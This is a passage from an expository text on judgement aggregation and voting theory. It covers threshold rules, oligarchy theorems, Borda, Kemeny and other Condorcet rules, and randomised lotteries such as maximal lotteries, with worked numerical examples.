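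A cycle of comparisons can be a lottery of this kind. Suppose 100 equally weighted people rank 100 alternatives in the rotating pattern described above. Each comparison in the cycle has a degree of 0.99, and each person's ranking violates exactly one of them. If we draw a person at random, the comparison their ranking violates is the winning ticket. The running example is a three-ticket lottery in which "a over b" has a 0.35 chance of winning, "b over c" has 0.25 and "c over a" has 0.40.

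Dietrich and List explain the parallel by matching voters with possible worlds. The share of voters who accept a proposition then behaves like its probability, and inconsistent majority judgements correspond to a person believing several propositions that are each probable but cannot all be true.

### Would a cleverer rule help?

A threshold is only one way to turn degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs, which Dietrich and List call belief binarisation. Another rule might use a different standard for each comparison, or accept a comparison at 0.7 but not at 0.8. Dietrich and List require only that a rule work for every coherent table, judge each proposition by its own degree alone, and leave the degrees unchanged when they are all already 0 or 1.

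If the group must also reach a consistent judgement on every pair, no rule meets these conditions for three or more alternatives. Suppose one did, and two people with equal weights applied it to their pooled degrees. By Arrow's theorem, one of them would be a dictator. But if one submits a, b, c and the other submits c, b, a, every pooled degree is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 if they exchange rankings. The rule would therefore give the same judgements after the exchange, whereas having a dictator would require the judgements to reverse.

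A group can leave some pairs undecided, so Dietrich and List require only that the accepted comparisons be consistent and deductively closed. The only rule that then remains is to accept a comparison when its degree is exactly 1.

For rankings, suppose the group accepts a over b at some degree q below 1. In a table where b over c is certain and a over c also has degree q, the group has to accept a over c. Repeating this step with other pairs shows that the group must accept every comparison that has degree q.

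Now let q be 0.95. Give the ranking a, b, c a weight of 0.90, and give b, c, a and c, a, b 0.05 each. The degrees for a over b and b over c are both 0.95, so the group accepts both and must also accept a over c, which has a degree of only 0.90. The doubt the group tolerates has doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. Repeating the argument lowers the acceptable degree from 0.90 to 0.80, then to 0.60 and then to 0.20.

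Finally, the ranking c, b, a gets a weight of 0.60, and the rankings b, c, a and c, a, b get 0.20 each. The degrees for a over b and b over c are now 0.20, and c over a is certain. The group accepts all three judgements, which form a cycle. Any other starting point below 1 leads to a cycle in the same way, after more or fewer doublings.

Dietrich and List (2019), in *The relation between degrees of belief and binary beliefs*, drop the assumption that the degrees settle every judgement and allow several sets of judgements to be permissible for the same table. The impossibility remains as long as some degree below 1 is enough to require acceptance of a comparison, whatever the other degrees are. The doubling argument still works because, if every permissible set contains "a over b" and "b over c", every permissible set also contains "a over c". Dietrich and List conclude that the impossibility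 comes from judging each proposition separately.

### Going straight from individual degrees to group judgements

A group could also skip the pooled table and work out its judgements directly from its members' degrees. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, study methods of this kind for groups of three or more. They impose four conditions:

- The judgement on a comparison depends only on the individual degrees for that comparison.
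- If everyone gives a comparison degree 1, the group accepts it.
- If everyone gives a comparison degree 0, the group does not accept it.
- The group's judgements are deductively closed.

The remaining methods are oligarchies, in which the group accepts a comparison if and only if every member of a fixed subgroup is certain of it. Wang and Kim prove that the remaining methods are all oligarchies exactly when the agenda is path-connected and even-negatable, two properties described earlier. The preference agenda has both when there are at least three alternatives.

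The doubling argument also explains this result for rankings. The first step is that higher individual degrees of belief never cause the group to stop accepting a judgement. Suppose the group accepts a over b and everyone is certain that b is above c. The group must then accept a over c, and each individual's degree for a over c can be anything from their degree for a over b up to 1.

Next, suppose the group accepts a comparison when Ann is 90 per cent sure of it and everyone else is certain. By repeatedly doubling her doubt, we find that the group also accepts a comparison when she gives it 0.8, 0.6 or 0.2. Now let her give 0.2 to a over b, 0.8 to b over c and 0 to a over c, which is coherent. The group accepts the first two, so it must accept the third, although Ann is certain that it is false. The group therefore either needs Ann to be completely certain of a comparison or can accept one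 that she completely rejects.

If the group can overrule Ann and can overrule Bob, it can overrule both together. Suppose only Ann rejects a over b, only Bob rejects b over c, and both reject a over c. The group accepts a over b and b over c, so it must also accept a over c, which overrules both of them. The fixed subgroup consists of the people the group can never overrule, and the condition on degree 0 guarantees that it has at least one member.

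In the running example, a subgroup of just the first individual accepts the ranking a, b, c. A subgroup of the first and second accepts only b over c, and a subgroup of all three accepts nothing. An oligarchy does not accept that one proposal is better than another even if every judge on a panel is 99 per cent sure that it is.

If the method must also treat all individuals alike, the subgroup has to be the whole group. And if the group must reach a consistent judgement on every pair, Wang and Kim show that no method is left.

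*Judgment aggregation without full rationality* (Dietrich and List, 2006) had already found oligarchies for individuals who submit yes-or-no judgements. Letting them submit degrees adds no better options. *Aggregating individual credences into collective binary beliefs* (Wang, 2024) argues that the problem is separate from both opinion pooling and the aggregation of yes-or-no judgements. For rankings, however, every oligarchy gives the same results as linear pooling with a threshold of 1, if its members have positive weights and everyone else has a weight of 0.

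### Judging several pairs together

Dietrich and List think that giving up pair-by-pair acceptance is the most acceptable way out. A group could, for instance, consider the comparisons in a fixed order. It accepts whatever follows from its earlier judgements, and applies a threshold to the rest unless the result would be inconsistent. In the running example, with a threshold of 1/2, a group that starts with a over b and b over c arrives at a, b, c. Starting with b over c and c over a leads to b, c, a, and starting with c over a and a over b leads to c, a, b. A chair who sets the order can therefore obtain any of the three rankings. (Some of the voting rules in the next section avoid this by taking the order from the degrees themselves.)

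Such a group may also accept comparisons with little support, as it does when it infers a over c from premises with degrees of 0.65 and 0.75. Using the safe threshold of (m − 1)/m before adding any consequences prevents cycles but still allows weak conclusions. A chain of m − 1 accepted comparisons guarantees only a degree above 1/m for its conclusion. With 18 proposals, the panel could accept a comparison that almost 94 per cent of the weight rejects.

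Another approach applies the threshold to whole rankings. *Aggregating Credences into a Belief* (Wang 2022) calls rules that do this world-threshold rules, because each ranking describes one way the world might be. If the group in the running example discards every ranking with a probability below 0.30, only (a, b, c) and (b, c, a) remain. Both put b above c, so the group accepts that comparison and leaves the other two pairs open. As long as at least one ranking remains, the group's judgements are consistent and closed, because they are what all the remaining rankings have in common.

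The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed a threshold that depends on the probabilities. It is the probability of a proposition that would stay more likely than not after any news compatible with it. In the running example, b over c passes this test. Even if the group learned that the ranking a, b, c was wrong, the degree for b over c would be 0.35/0.60 ≈ 0.58. The same news would reduce the degree for a over b to 0.25/0.60 ≈ 0.42. The threshold is therefore 0.75, and b over c is the only comparison that reaches it.

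Both methods require probabilities for complete rankings, which the pairwise table often does not determine.

### Accepting fewer consequences

A group can instead use the threshold (m − 1)/m without adding the consequences of the judgements it accepts. Dietrich and List find this reasonable when there are many complex propositions, because nobody can work out everything that follows from all their beliefs. This reason is weak for rankings, because a computer can quickly find every consequence.

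A better defence is that doubts add up. If a panel is 95 per cent sure of each of the 17 comparisons in a chain of 18 proposals, coherence guarantees only that its degree of belief in the first proposal being better than the last is at least 0.15. The panel has good reason to accept each comparison and suspend judgement on the conclusion. Its minutes would then list well-supported statements that readers should not combine. But it is odd to tell readers that a is better than b and b is better than c, and expect them not to conclude that a is better than c.

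### Restricting the profiles

Low thresholds work if the individuals' rankings are similar enough in structure, as in the earlier example of tax rates. Suppose a, b and c are a low, a medium and a high rate, and nobody ranks the medium rate last. Anyone who puts a above b must then have the ranking a, b, c, which also puts a above c. The degree for a over c is therefore at least as high as the degree for a over b, so if the premises "a over b" and "b over c" both pass the threshold, "a over c" does too. The same is true of every other pair of premises whose degrees could both exceed 1/2, so any threshold from 1/2 upwards gives consistent and closed judgements.

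The running example has no such structure, because each alternative comes last in one of the rankings. If the third individual's ranking changes from c, a, b to c, b, a, nobody ranks b last. The degrees become 0.60 for b over a, 0.75 for b over c and 0.60 for c over a, and a threshold of 1/2 gives the ranking b, c, a.

This restriction is plausible for tax rates and for parties on a left-right scale, but there is no reason to expect it of judges who rank 18 research proposals by quality. Discussion before the vote may make their rankings more alike, but the panel cannot count on that when it chooses its rule. The panel could check its table for cycles and use a low threshold only if it found none, but its judgement on one pair would then depend on the other pairs.

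### Do groups need yes-or-no judgements?

In *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation*, Pivato (2008) proves an earlier impossibility theorem about turning a group's probabilities into true-or-false verdicts, and argues that groups seldom need such verdicts. A group that has to act can choose the action with the highest expected utility, which requires probabilities and a measure of how good each outcome would be.

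The hospital from an earlier section, whose panel had a 0.65 degree of belief that a new drug is better than the old one, could decide this way. Suppose switching would bring a benefit of 10 if the new drug is better and a loss of 30 if it is worse. The expected result of switching is 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −4, so the hospital should keep the old drug. A yes-or-no judgement that the new drug is better would have favoured switching.

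Courts are a harder case, because the law may require them to find that a contract either existed or did not. Pivato accepts that reasoning from rights and duties needs true-or-false answers and considers this a defect of such reasoning, but that is unlikely to help a judge who still has to make a finding.

The friends planning a holiday cannot use expected utility in this way either, because their degrees are only shares of support. They need another way to use the table to make a choice.

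## Which voting rules can be computed from the collective degrees?

The three friends can choose a destination with a voting rule. Some voting rules need only the table of collective degrees, but others need the friends' individual rankings.

In 1977, Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules into three classes by the information they use. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) describes these classes.

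| Class | What the rule uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | which side has the majority on each pair | Copeland |
| C2 | the size of each majority as well | Borda, Kemeny, minimax, ranked pairs |
| C3 | something the pairwise table does not contain | plurality, instant-runoff voting |

The classes are not ordered by how much information a rule uses. Plurality uses only first places, electing the alternative that the most people rank first, but it belongs to C3 because a pairwise table does not show how many people rank each alternative first. Splitting the ranking a, b, c into pairs loses the fact that the same person put a above b and b above c.

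### Two elections with the same table

Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the next choice on each ballot. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) applies it to elections between a Democrat (D), a moderate Republican (M) and a more extreme Republican (R).

| Ranking | First election | Second election |
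|---|---|---|
| D, M, R | 40% | 37% |
| D, R, M | 0% | 3% |
| R, M, D | 32% | 29% |
| M, R, D | 28% | 31% |

In both elections, P(D over M) and P(D over R) are 0.40 and P(M over R) is 0.68. Instant-runoff voting eliminates M in the first election, and R then beats D by 60 to 40. In the second, it eliminates R, and M beats D by the same margin. Since the collective degrees are the same but the winners differ, the instant-runoff winner cannot be computed from the degrees alone.

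Plurality elects D in both elections, but R comes second in the first and M in the second. The winner can change too. Two distributions in an earlier section yielded the same table, but plurality would elect b from one and a from the other.

This counts against plurality and instant-runoff voting if a rule ought to use only the table, but not otherwise. Ding and colleagues defend a condition they call Preferential Equality, which says that if two voters both rank x immediately above y, the result should be the same whichever voter swaps x and y. Every rule that uses only the table satisfies this condition when voters have equal weight, because either swap changes the table in the same way.

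Instant-runoff voting violates it. Suppose the four rankings are initially held by 37, 3, 32 and 28 per cent of the voters, so that R wins. If the 3 per cent who rank D, R, M swap the two Republicans, this produces the first election, and R still wins. If instead 3 per cent of the voters who rank R, M, D make the same swap, this produces the second election, and M wins. Ding and colleagues reduced real political elections to their three leading candidates and looked for groups with unequal influence of this kind. Among elections where no candidate had a majority of first places, they found such groups in at least 9 per cent in one collection and 17 per cent in another.

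They prove that a rule for complete rankings uses only the margins in votes if and only if it satisfies Preferential Equality and Neutral Reversal. Neutral Reversal requires that adding two voters with opposite rankings never change the result. Both conditions are open to question. If voters are sure of their first choice but order the rest at random, a swap at the top deserves more weight than one further down. And one might see two voters who rank a, b, c and c, b, a as jointly favouring b as a compromise, instead of cancelling out.

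### Five rules, one table

In the full table for the running example, each row gives one alternative's degrees over the others.

| | over a | over b | over c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| b | 0.35 | – | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.25 | – | 0.85 |

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda presented to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, gives an alternative one point for each alternative ranked below it on a ballot. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, notes that an alternative's score is the number of times it beats another alternative, added up over all the ballots. When the ballots are weighted, the score is the total of the alternative's row in the table of collective degrees. The Borda ranking is b, a, c, so b wins.

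John Kemeny's rule (1959) chooses a whole ranking, the one that disagrees with the individuals' rankings on the fewest pairs. Equivalently, it adds up the degrees for the comparisons in each ranking and picks the ranking with the highest total. Here it picks a, b, c, whose total is 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.80. The other totals are 1.70 for b, c, a; 1.50 each for b, a, c and c, a, b; 1.30 for a, c, b; and 1.20 for c, b, a.

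Minimax elects the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest. The worst defeat is 0.60 to 0.40 for a (against c), 0.65 to 0.35 for b, and 0.75 to 0.25 for c, so a wins.

Ranked pairs, a rule that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, accepts majority comparisons from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts b over c (0.75) and then a over b (0.65), but skips c over a (0.60). The result is again a, b, c.

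Copeland's rule scores each alternative by the number of alternatives it beats by a majority minus the number that beat it. Here each alternative has one win and one loss, so all three tie. The friends would need another way to decide, such as drawing lots.

With only three alternatives, Kemeny's rule, minimax and ranked pairs always agree on the winner unless there are ties, because all three resolve a cycle by dropping its smallest majority. With more alternatives they can disagree, but all three, like Copeland's rule, elect any alternative that beats every other by a majority. Such an alternative is called a Condorcet winner, and a rule that always elects it is Condorcet-consistent. M is the Condorcet winner in both American elections above, but instant-runoff voting eliminates M first in one of them.

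Cycles like the one in the running example seem to be rare in politics. In the data that Ding and colleagues use, only one of 364 political elections in one collection and two of 458 in another had no Condorcet winner. In two collections of online polls, 21 and 27 per cent had no Condorcet winner, but those polls averaged only about 9 and 27 voters, which makes ties more likely.

### Why Borda chooses b

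A majority with total weight 0.65 prefers a to b, but b has the higher Borda score. The difference between two Borda scores is the weighted average number of places by which individuals rank one alternative above the other. The individuals with weights 0.40 and 0.25 rank a one place above b, and the one with weight 0.35 ranks b two places above a, so the average for a over b is 0.40 + 0.25 − 2(0.35) = −0.05 places. Under minimax, b's large win over c cannot offset its loss to a.

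Brandt and colleagues describe the same disagreement by dividing the margins into a cyclic part and a remainder. The margins around the running example's cycle are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, which average 1/3, so the cyclic part is a margin of 1/3 on each comparison. Subtracting it leaves b ahead of a by about 0.03, b ahead of c by 0.17 and a ahead of c by 0.13. Apart from ties, the remainders always form a ranking, which is the Borda ranking. The Borda count discards the cyclic part, whereas Condorcet-consistent rules use both parts.

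Condorcet thought that Borda's method gave absurd results, and Young reports the example he used.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | Peter, Paul, Jack |
| 1 | Peter, Jack, Paul |
| 29 | Paul, Peter, Jack |
| 10 | Paul, Jack, Peter |
| 10 | Jack, Peter, Paul |
| 1 | Jack, Paul, Peter |

Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but Paul has the highest Borda score, with 109 to Peter's 101 and Jack's 33. Condorcet objected that Borda's method uses comparisons with Jack to judge between Peter and Paul.

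A supporter of Borda can answer by cancelling voters. Ten voters with each of the rankings Peter, Paul, Jack; Paul, Jack, Peter; and Jack, Peter, Paul form a symmetrical cycle, which gives no reason to favour any candidate. One voter with each of the other three rankings forms the reverse cycle. Removing these 33 voters leaves 48, who all rank Jack last. Of these, 28 rank Paul first and 20 rank Peter first, so Paul beats Peter.

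Condorcet's supporters can reply that 21 of the 33 cancelled voters preferred Peter to Paul, so the group was not neutral between them. Both sides accept that a symmetrical cycle on its own is a tie, but they disagree about whether it should still count as a tie when other voters are added.

### Merging two groups

This disagreement can be made precise using reinforcement, the condition that when two separate groups have at least one winner in common, the merged group elects exactly the winners they share. Suppose six people are divided equally among the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. A rule that treats all people and all alternatives alike must declare a three-way tie. In a second group, two people rank b, a, c and one ranks a, b, c, so b is the Condorcet winner. By reinforcement, b alone should win when the groups merge. But in the merged group, a beats both b and c by five votes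 to four, so every Condorcet-consistent rule elects a. The Borda scores are 11 for b, 10 for a and 6 for c, so the Borda rule elects b.

John Smith (1973) and Young (1975) proved that the rules that satisfy reinforcement and treat all people alike and all alternatives alike are exactly the scoring rules, which give fixed points for each place on a ballot. (A second scoring rule may break ties.) Plurality and the Borda count are scoring rules. If the result must also depend only on the pairwise table, Preferential Equality applies, so swapping two neighbours must have the same effect everywhere on a ballot, and points must change by the same amount with each step down. The Borda count is the only such scoring rule that gives more points to higher places. Young had already characterised the Borda count in 1974, with reinforcement as the central condition.

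Kemeny's rule avoids the conflict because its result is a ranking instead of a winner. In 1978, Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that among rules that produce rankings, it is the only one that treats alternatives alike, is Condorcet-consistent and satisfies reinforcement. In this version, reinforcement applies only when two groups share a winning ranking. Kemeny's rule produces a tie between a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b for the group of six, and selects b > a > c for the group of three. The two groups share no winning ranking, so reinforcement does not restrict the result for the merged group.

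How much this matters depends on how much weight one gives reinforcement. Brandt and colleagues note that people seldom cite its failure against Condorcet-consistent rules. These rules also have a related, more serious failure. With four or more alternatives, any Condorcet-consistent rule that always picks a single winner sometimes gives a voter a better result for abstaining than for voting honestly. The Borda count with a fixed tie-breaking order never does this.

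Minimax does guarantee the weaker property that adding a voter who ranks the winner first cannot make that winner lose. The new ballot reduces each of the winner's defeats by one vote, and it cannot reduce anyone else's worst defeat by more than one.

### The ranking most likely to be true

If the alternatives have a correct order, one can ask which ranking is most likely to be correct. Condorcet extended his jury model to rankings by assuming that voters judge every pair independently, always with the same probability of being correct, which is greater than one half. According to Young, Condorcet solved the problem for three alternatives but seems to have become confused about larger numbers of alternatives. Young's solution is Kemeny's rule.

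Suppose the running example's weights come from 20 equal voters, of whom 8 rank a, b, c; 7 rank b, c, a; and 5 rank c, a, b. Together they make 60 comparisons. If a, b, c is the true ranking, 36 are correct and 24 wrong, so the probability of such votes is proportional to p³⁶ × (1 − p)²⁴. If b, c, a is true, only 34 are correct. Since p exceeds 1 − p, the ranking most likely to be true is the one that agrees with the most comparisons, which is the Kemeny ranking. The model allows a voter's comparisons to form a cycle, but excluding cycles scales all the probabilities equally. If voters differ in skill, the same argument gives each of them the log-odds weight from an earlier section.

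The most likely ranking does not always start with the alternative most likely to be best. The following figures assume that all six rankings were equally likely before the vote.

| Chance of judging a pair correctly | a, b, c is true | a is best | b is best | c is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 51% | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

When voters are barely better than chance (in this example, less than about 52.5 per cent accurate), a, b, c is still the most likely ranking, but b is slightly more likely than a to be best. In his earlier *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, Young concluded that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best alternative. A panel that funds one proposal may therefore want a different rule from a panel that publishes a ranking.

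The model also solves a problem from the section on accuracy, where applying the jury formula to each pair gave incoherent degrees for three judges with an accuracy of 0.7. Calculating with whole rankings gives each of the three submitted rankings probability 0.7/3 and each of the others 0.3/3. The degrees for a over b, b over c and c over a are then all about 0.57 and sum to 1.70.

Equal accuracy on every pair is a strong assumption, since similar proposals are harder to tell apart. Judges who share a source also do not make independent mistakes. The argument does not apply to the friends, who have no correct ranking to find, but Young points out that the same rule can serve as a fair compromise because it produces the ranking with the fewest disagreements.

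### How independence disappears

Under linear pooling, the degree for a over b never depends on where anyone ranks c, but the order of a and b in a ranking computed from the collective degrees can depend on it. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) gives an example with two blocs of voters.

| | 45% rank | 55% rank | Borda scores for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | a, c, b | b, a, c | 1.45, 1.10, 0.45 |
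| After | a, b, c | b, a, c | 1.45, 1.55, 0 |

Nobody changes their mind about a and b, so P(a over b) stays at 0.45. But P(b over c) rises from 0.55 to 1, which adds 0.45 to b's score and moves b above a.

The example also shows how voters can manipulate the result. If the smaller bloc really ranks a, b, c, it can pretend to prefer c to b and so make a the winner, even though 55 per cent rank b first. This does not work under Condorcet-consistent rules, because b beats each of the others with at least 0.55 whether or not the bloc misreports its ranking.

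Those rules lose independence when there is a cycle. In the running example, Kemeny's rule gives a, b, c. If the first individual moves b to the bottom, changing their ranking to a, c, b, then P(b over c) falls from 0.75 to 0.35 and c becomes the Condorcet winner. Kemeny's rule now gives c, a, b, which reverses the order of a and c even though P(c over a) is still 0.60.

Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, explain such changes by distinguishing the advantage of one alternative over another from the standard that advantage must meet before the group ranks one above the other. The advantage depends only on how people rank that pair, but the standard may depend on the rest of the profile. If two of three people prefer a to b, that may be enough when everyone ranks c last. It cannot be enough when the three rankings form a symmetrical cycle, because a two-to-one majority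 would then justify all three comparisons in the cycle. On this account, a collective degree measures an advantage, and pooling does not set the standard.

The account allows a third alternative to remove a verdict but not to reverse it. Split Cycle, one of the rules that Holliday and Kelley examine, follows this pattern by discarding the smallest majority in each cycle without replacing it. In the running example, it accepts a over b and b over c but leaves a and c unranked, and a wins because no accepted comparison counts against it. When the first individual moves b, the rule then ranks c over a. The drawback is that the result is incomplete and sometimes intransitive. With four or more alternatives, a rule that respects unanimity and always gives a complete ranking, with or without ties, can avoid reversals only if there is one person whose preferences the group never reverses.

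### The recent case for Borda

Maskin argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because a third alternative can provide information about how strongly people prefer a to b. The ranking a, c, b suggests a larger gap between a and b than the ranking a, b, c, because c fits between them. He proves that the expected gap is larger when c is in between, if nothing distinguishes the three alternatives beforehand. The earlier point about judges who rank two proposals far apart applies the same idea to beliefs.

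Maskin therefore weakens independence. The group's order of a and b may depend only on how each person orders them and how many alternatives each person puts between them. The weaker condition still rules out plurality and instant-runoff voting, which let a third candidate decide an election by splitting one side's first-place votes.

The three rankings of the running example show how the weaker condition leads to the Borda count. If each has a third of the weight, symmetry requires a tie between a and b, and P(a over b) is 2/3. The rankings a, b, c and c, a, b both put a directly above b, so moving weight between them must preserve the tie. If extra support for a breaks the tie in its favour, the group must rank a above b exactly when P(a over b) is more than 2/3. The same threshold applies to b over c and c over a. In the running example, b over c passes it at 0.75, but a over b, at 0.65,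 and c over a do not. The group therefore ranks b above a and a above c, which matches the Borda ranking.

Maskin's theorem needs further conditions to cover all profiles. The rule must treat all people equally and all alternatives equally, respond to extra support, and have no sudden jumps. When several groups arrive at the same strict ranking, the alternative at its top must also come first when the groups are merged. This last condition is much weaker than reinforcement, and nearly every rule in use satisfies it, but the theorem fails without it. Maskin credits the counterexample to Gabriel Gendler, whose *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) deals with such non-Borda rules.

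The theorem assumes infinitely many voters, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite groups by requiring that a small change in the voters' preferences not affect the result too much. The theorem does not directly cover groups with unequal weights, because it requires that voters be treated alike. Adding up the rows of a weighted table satisfies all the other conditions, but Maskin leaves open which other rules do.

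Supporters of Condorcet's approach can accept this mathematics and still reject the inference about strength of preference. Someone may rank c between a and b because c happens to be on the list, and adding near-copies of c would widen the apparent gap between a and b without changing how that person feels about them. Majority comparisons don't require this inference. Supporters can also object that if the group chooses Paul when Peter is the Condorcet winner, a majority would vote to replace Paul with Peter.

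Baldwin's and Nanson's rules use Borda scores and always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Baldwin's rule removes the alternative with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores without it, and repeats this until one alternative is left. Nanson's rule removes every alternative with a below-average score in each round. A Condorcet winner has a degree above one half against every rival, so its score is always above average and it survives every round. In the running example, both rules first remove c, whose score is 0.85, and then choose a over b by 0.65 to 0.35. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) studies sets of conditions for both rules. The Weak Faithfulness condition cannot be dropped, because rules that reverse the scores satisfy all the other conditions.

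## Can the collective degrees serve as chances of being chosen?

The three friends could also choose by random dictatorship, in which they draw one individual, each with a probability equal to his or her weight, and follow that person's ranking. If only the coast (a) and the mountains (b) are available, they go to the coast whenever they draw someone who ranks a above b. This happens with probability equal to the total weight of those people, which is P(a over b), or 0.65. The same is true of every other pair, so under random dictatorship each collective degree is the probability that one option is chosen when only the two are available. McLennan's theorem that power is additive is in effect a theorem about this procedure.

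When all three destinations are available, the friends go to the drawn individual's first choice. In the running example, a has a chance of 0.40, b of 0.35 and c of 0.25. The friends have to know everyone's first choice to run this lottery. A group that voted in secret on one pair at a time has only the table of degrees, and groups with the same table can have different first choices.

### From pairs to longer lists

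Sprumont studies how such a group could proceed. His "extension rule" takes a coherent table and, for every set of alternatives, gives each member a chance of being chosen. When the set contains only x and y, the chance of choosing x must be P(x over y).

His main requirement is that the chances fit a single probability distribution over rankings. For every set, an alternative's chance of being chosen must equal the probability that it ranks highest in that set. Adding alternatives to a set can therefore never raise the chance of one already in it.

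Sprumont shows that some extension rules meet this requirement and also treat all alternatives alike. Suppose P(a over b) and P(c over a) are both 2/3 and P(b over c) is 1/3. Three sets of rankings can produce these values, and each needs all of its rankings to do so.

| Rankings and their probabilities | a wins | b wins | c wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc 1/3, cab 1/3, cba 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| acb 1/3, cab 1/3, bca 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
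| cab 2/3, bac 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average | 2/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 |

One rule applies random dictatorship to each set and averages the results, as in the bottom row. Another uses the distribution that spreads probability over the rankings as evenly as possible, which gives a, b and c chances of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Both rules are impartial, so a group needs another reason to prefer one.

With three or more alternatives, no extension rule can be linear and also give sensible results for unanimous groups, in which the alternative that everyone ranks first should be certain to win. A rule is linear if, when two groups merge, the chances in the merged group are the weighted average of the chances in the two groups. It is natural to ask this of the lottery because pooled degrees behave this way.

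The table in which every degree is 1/2 shows why. If half the group ranks a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, linearity gives a and c a chance of 1/2 each. If half ranks a, c, b and the other half b, c, a, linearity gives a and b a chance of 1/2 each. Both groups produce the same table, so the rule would have to assign two different sets of chances to it.

Sprumont's version of independence, which requires that the chances for a set depend only on the degrees among its members, causes a similar conflict. With four or more alternatives, no extension rule can satisfy it and also ensure that adding an alternative never raises the chance of one already in the set.

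Suppose a, b and c are tied with one another at 1/2, and a fourth alternative, d, gets 0.4 against a and 0.9 against each of b and c. If adding an alternative never raises the chances of the others, then b and c can each win from the full list with a chance of at most 0.1, and d with at most 0.4. That leaves at least 0.4 for a, and a's chance cannot fall when d is removed, so a must have a chance of at least 0.4 among a, b and c. If d instead gets 0.4 against b and 0.9 against a and c, the same argument gives b a chance of at least 0.4, and likewise for c. The degrees among a, b and c are the same in all three cases, so independence requires their chances to be the same too. Those chances would then sum to at least 1.2, which is impossible.

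Random dictatorship avoids both conflicts because it uses the rankings themselves. Sprumont describes two groups of ten voters whose rankings of four alternatives produce the same table. When only three of the alternatives are available, random dictatorship gives them chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in one group, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the other.

### When the table is enough

In the running example, only one distribution over rankings fits the table, so anyone who has the table can work out the chances 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 without seeing a ballot. Most tables fit many distributions, but a group can still find the chances if it knows that its members' rankings belong to a suitable family.

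Sprumont calls these families sequentially binary. One builds each ranking from the bottom up, and at every step only two alternatives are candidates for the lowest free place. One of them takes it, and the other remains a candidate for the next place up. The choice of candidates may depend on which alternatives already have places, but not on the order of those alternatives. Such a family has 4 of the 6 rankings of three alternatives, or 8 of the 24 rankings of four. Any two distributions over the family that produce the same table also produce the same chances for every set. If one adds even one more ranking to the family, this is no longer guaranteed.

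The best-known example is the family of rankings of tax rates from an earlier section, in which people like rates less the further they are from their favourite. Suppose a, b and c are a low, a medium and a high rate. Everyone whose favourite is low or medium prefers b to c, and only those whose favourite is low prefer a to b. The chance of b is therefore

P(b over c) − P(a over b).

If the third individual in the running example ranks c, b, a instead of c, a, b, the rankings belong to this family. The chance of a is then P(a over b) = 0.40, the chance of b is P(b over c) − P(a over b) = 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35, and c has the remaining 0.25. Within such a family, the extension rule also satisfies linearity and independence, so Sprumont's conflicts do not arise.

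### Three lotteries compared

A group can also drop the requirement that the chances fit a distribution over rankings. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt 2017) compares random dictatorship with two lotteries that need only the pairwise table. They give quite different chances in the running example.

| Lottery | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Proportional Borda | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
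| Maximal lottery | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Proportional Borda makes each alternative's chance proportional to its Borda score. The scores are 1.05, 1.10 and 0.85, which sum to 3, so a has a chance of 1.05/3 = 0.35. The friends could get the same chances by drawing a pair of destinations at random, then drawing an individual, and going to whichever of the two that individual prefers.

This is an extension rule, since with only two alternatives the chances equal the collective degrees. It is also linear, so it must give bad results for unanimous groups. If all three friends rank a, b, c, they still go to b with probability 1/3, although everyone would rather go to a. The problem grows with the length of the list. If every judge on the grant panel submitted the same ranking of the 18 proposals, the best one would win with probability only 17/153, or 1/9.

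Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in 1984, extend the idea of a Condorcet winner to lotteries. They can be defined through a game in which two players each name an alternative. If the alternatives differ, the player whose alternative a majority prefers receives the majority margin from the other player. A maximal lottery gives the probabilities with which a player can name alternatives at random and never lose on average, whatever the other player does. Such a lottery exists by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, because the game is symmetric and zero-sum.

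In the running example, the margins are 0.30 for a over b, 0.50 for b over c and 0.20 for c over a. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of naming a, b and c. To avoid an average loss against each alternative, a player needs

- against a: 0.20r − 0.30q ≥ 0
- against b: 0.30p − 0.50r ≥ 0
- against c: 0.50q − 0.20p ≥ 0.

If any of the three probabilities were 0, these conditions would force the other two to be 0 as well, so all three are positive. Multiplying the left-hand sides by p, q and r respectively and adding the results gives 0, because all the terms cancel. Since none of the left-hand sides is negative, each must be 0, so r = 1.5q and p = 2.5q. The probabilities sum to 1, so they are 0.50 for a, 0.20 for b and 0.30 for c. Each alternative's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two.

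*Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) uses the collective degrees as payoffs in the same game. The maximal lottery then guarantees an average payoff of at least 1/2. For example, counting a draw as 1/2, its average payoff against a is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.50.

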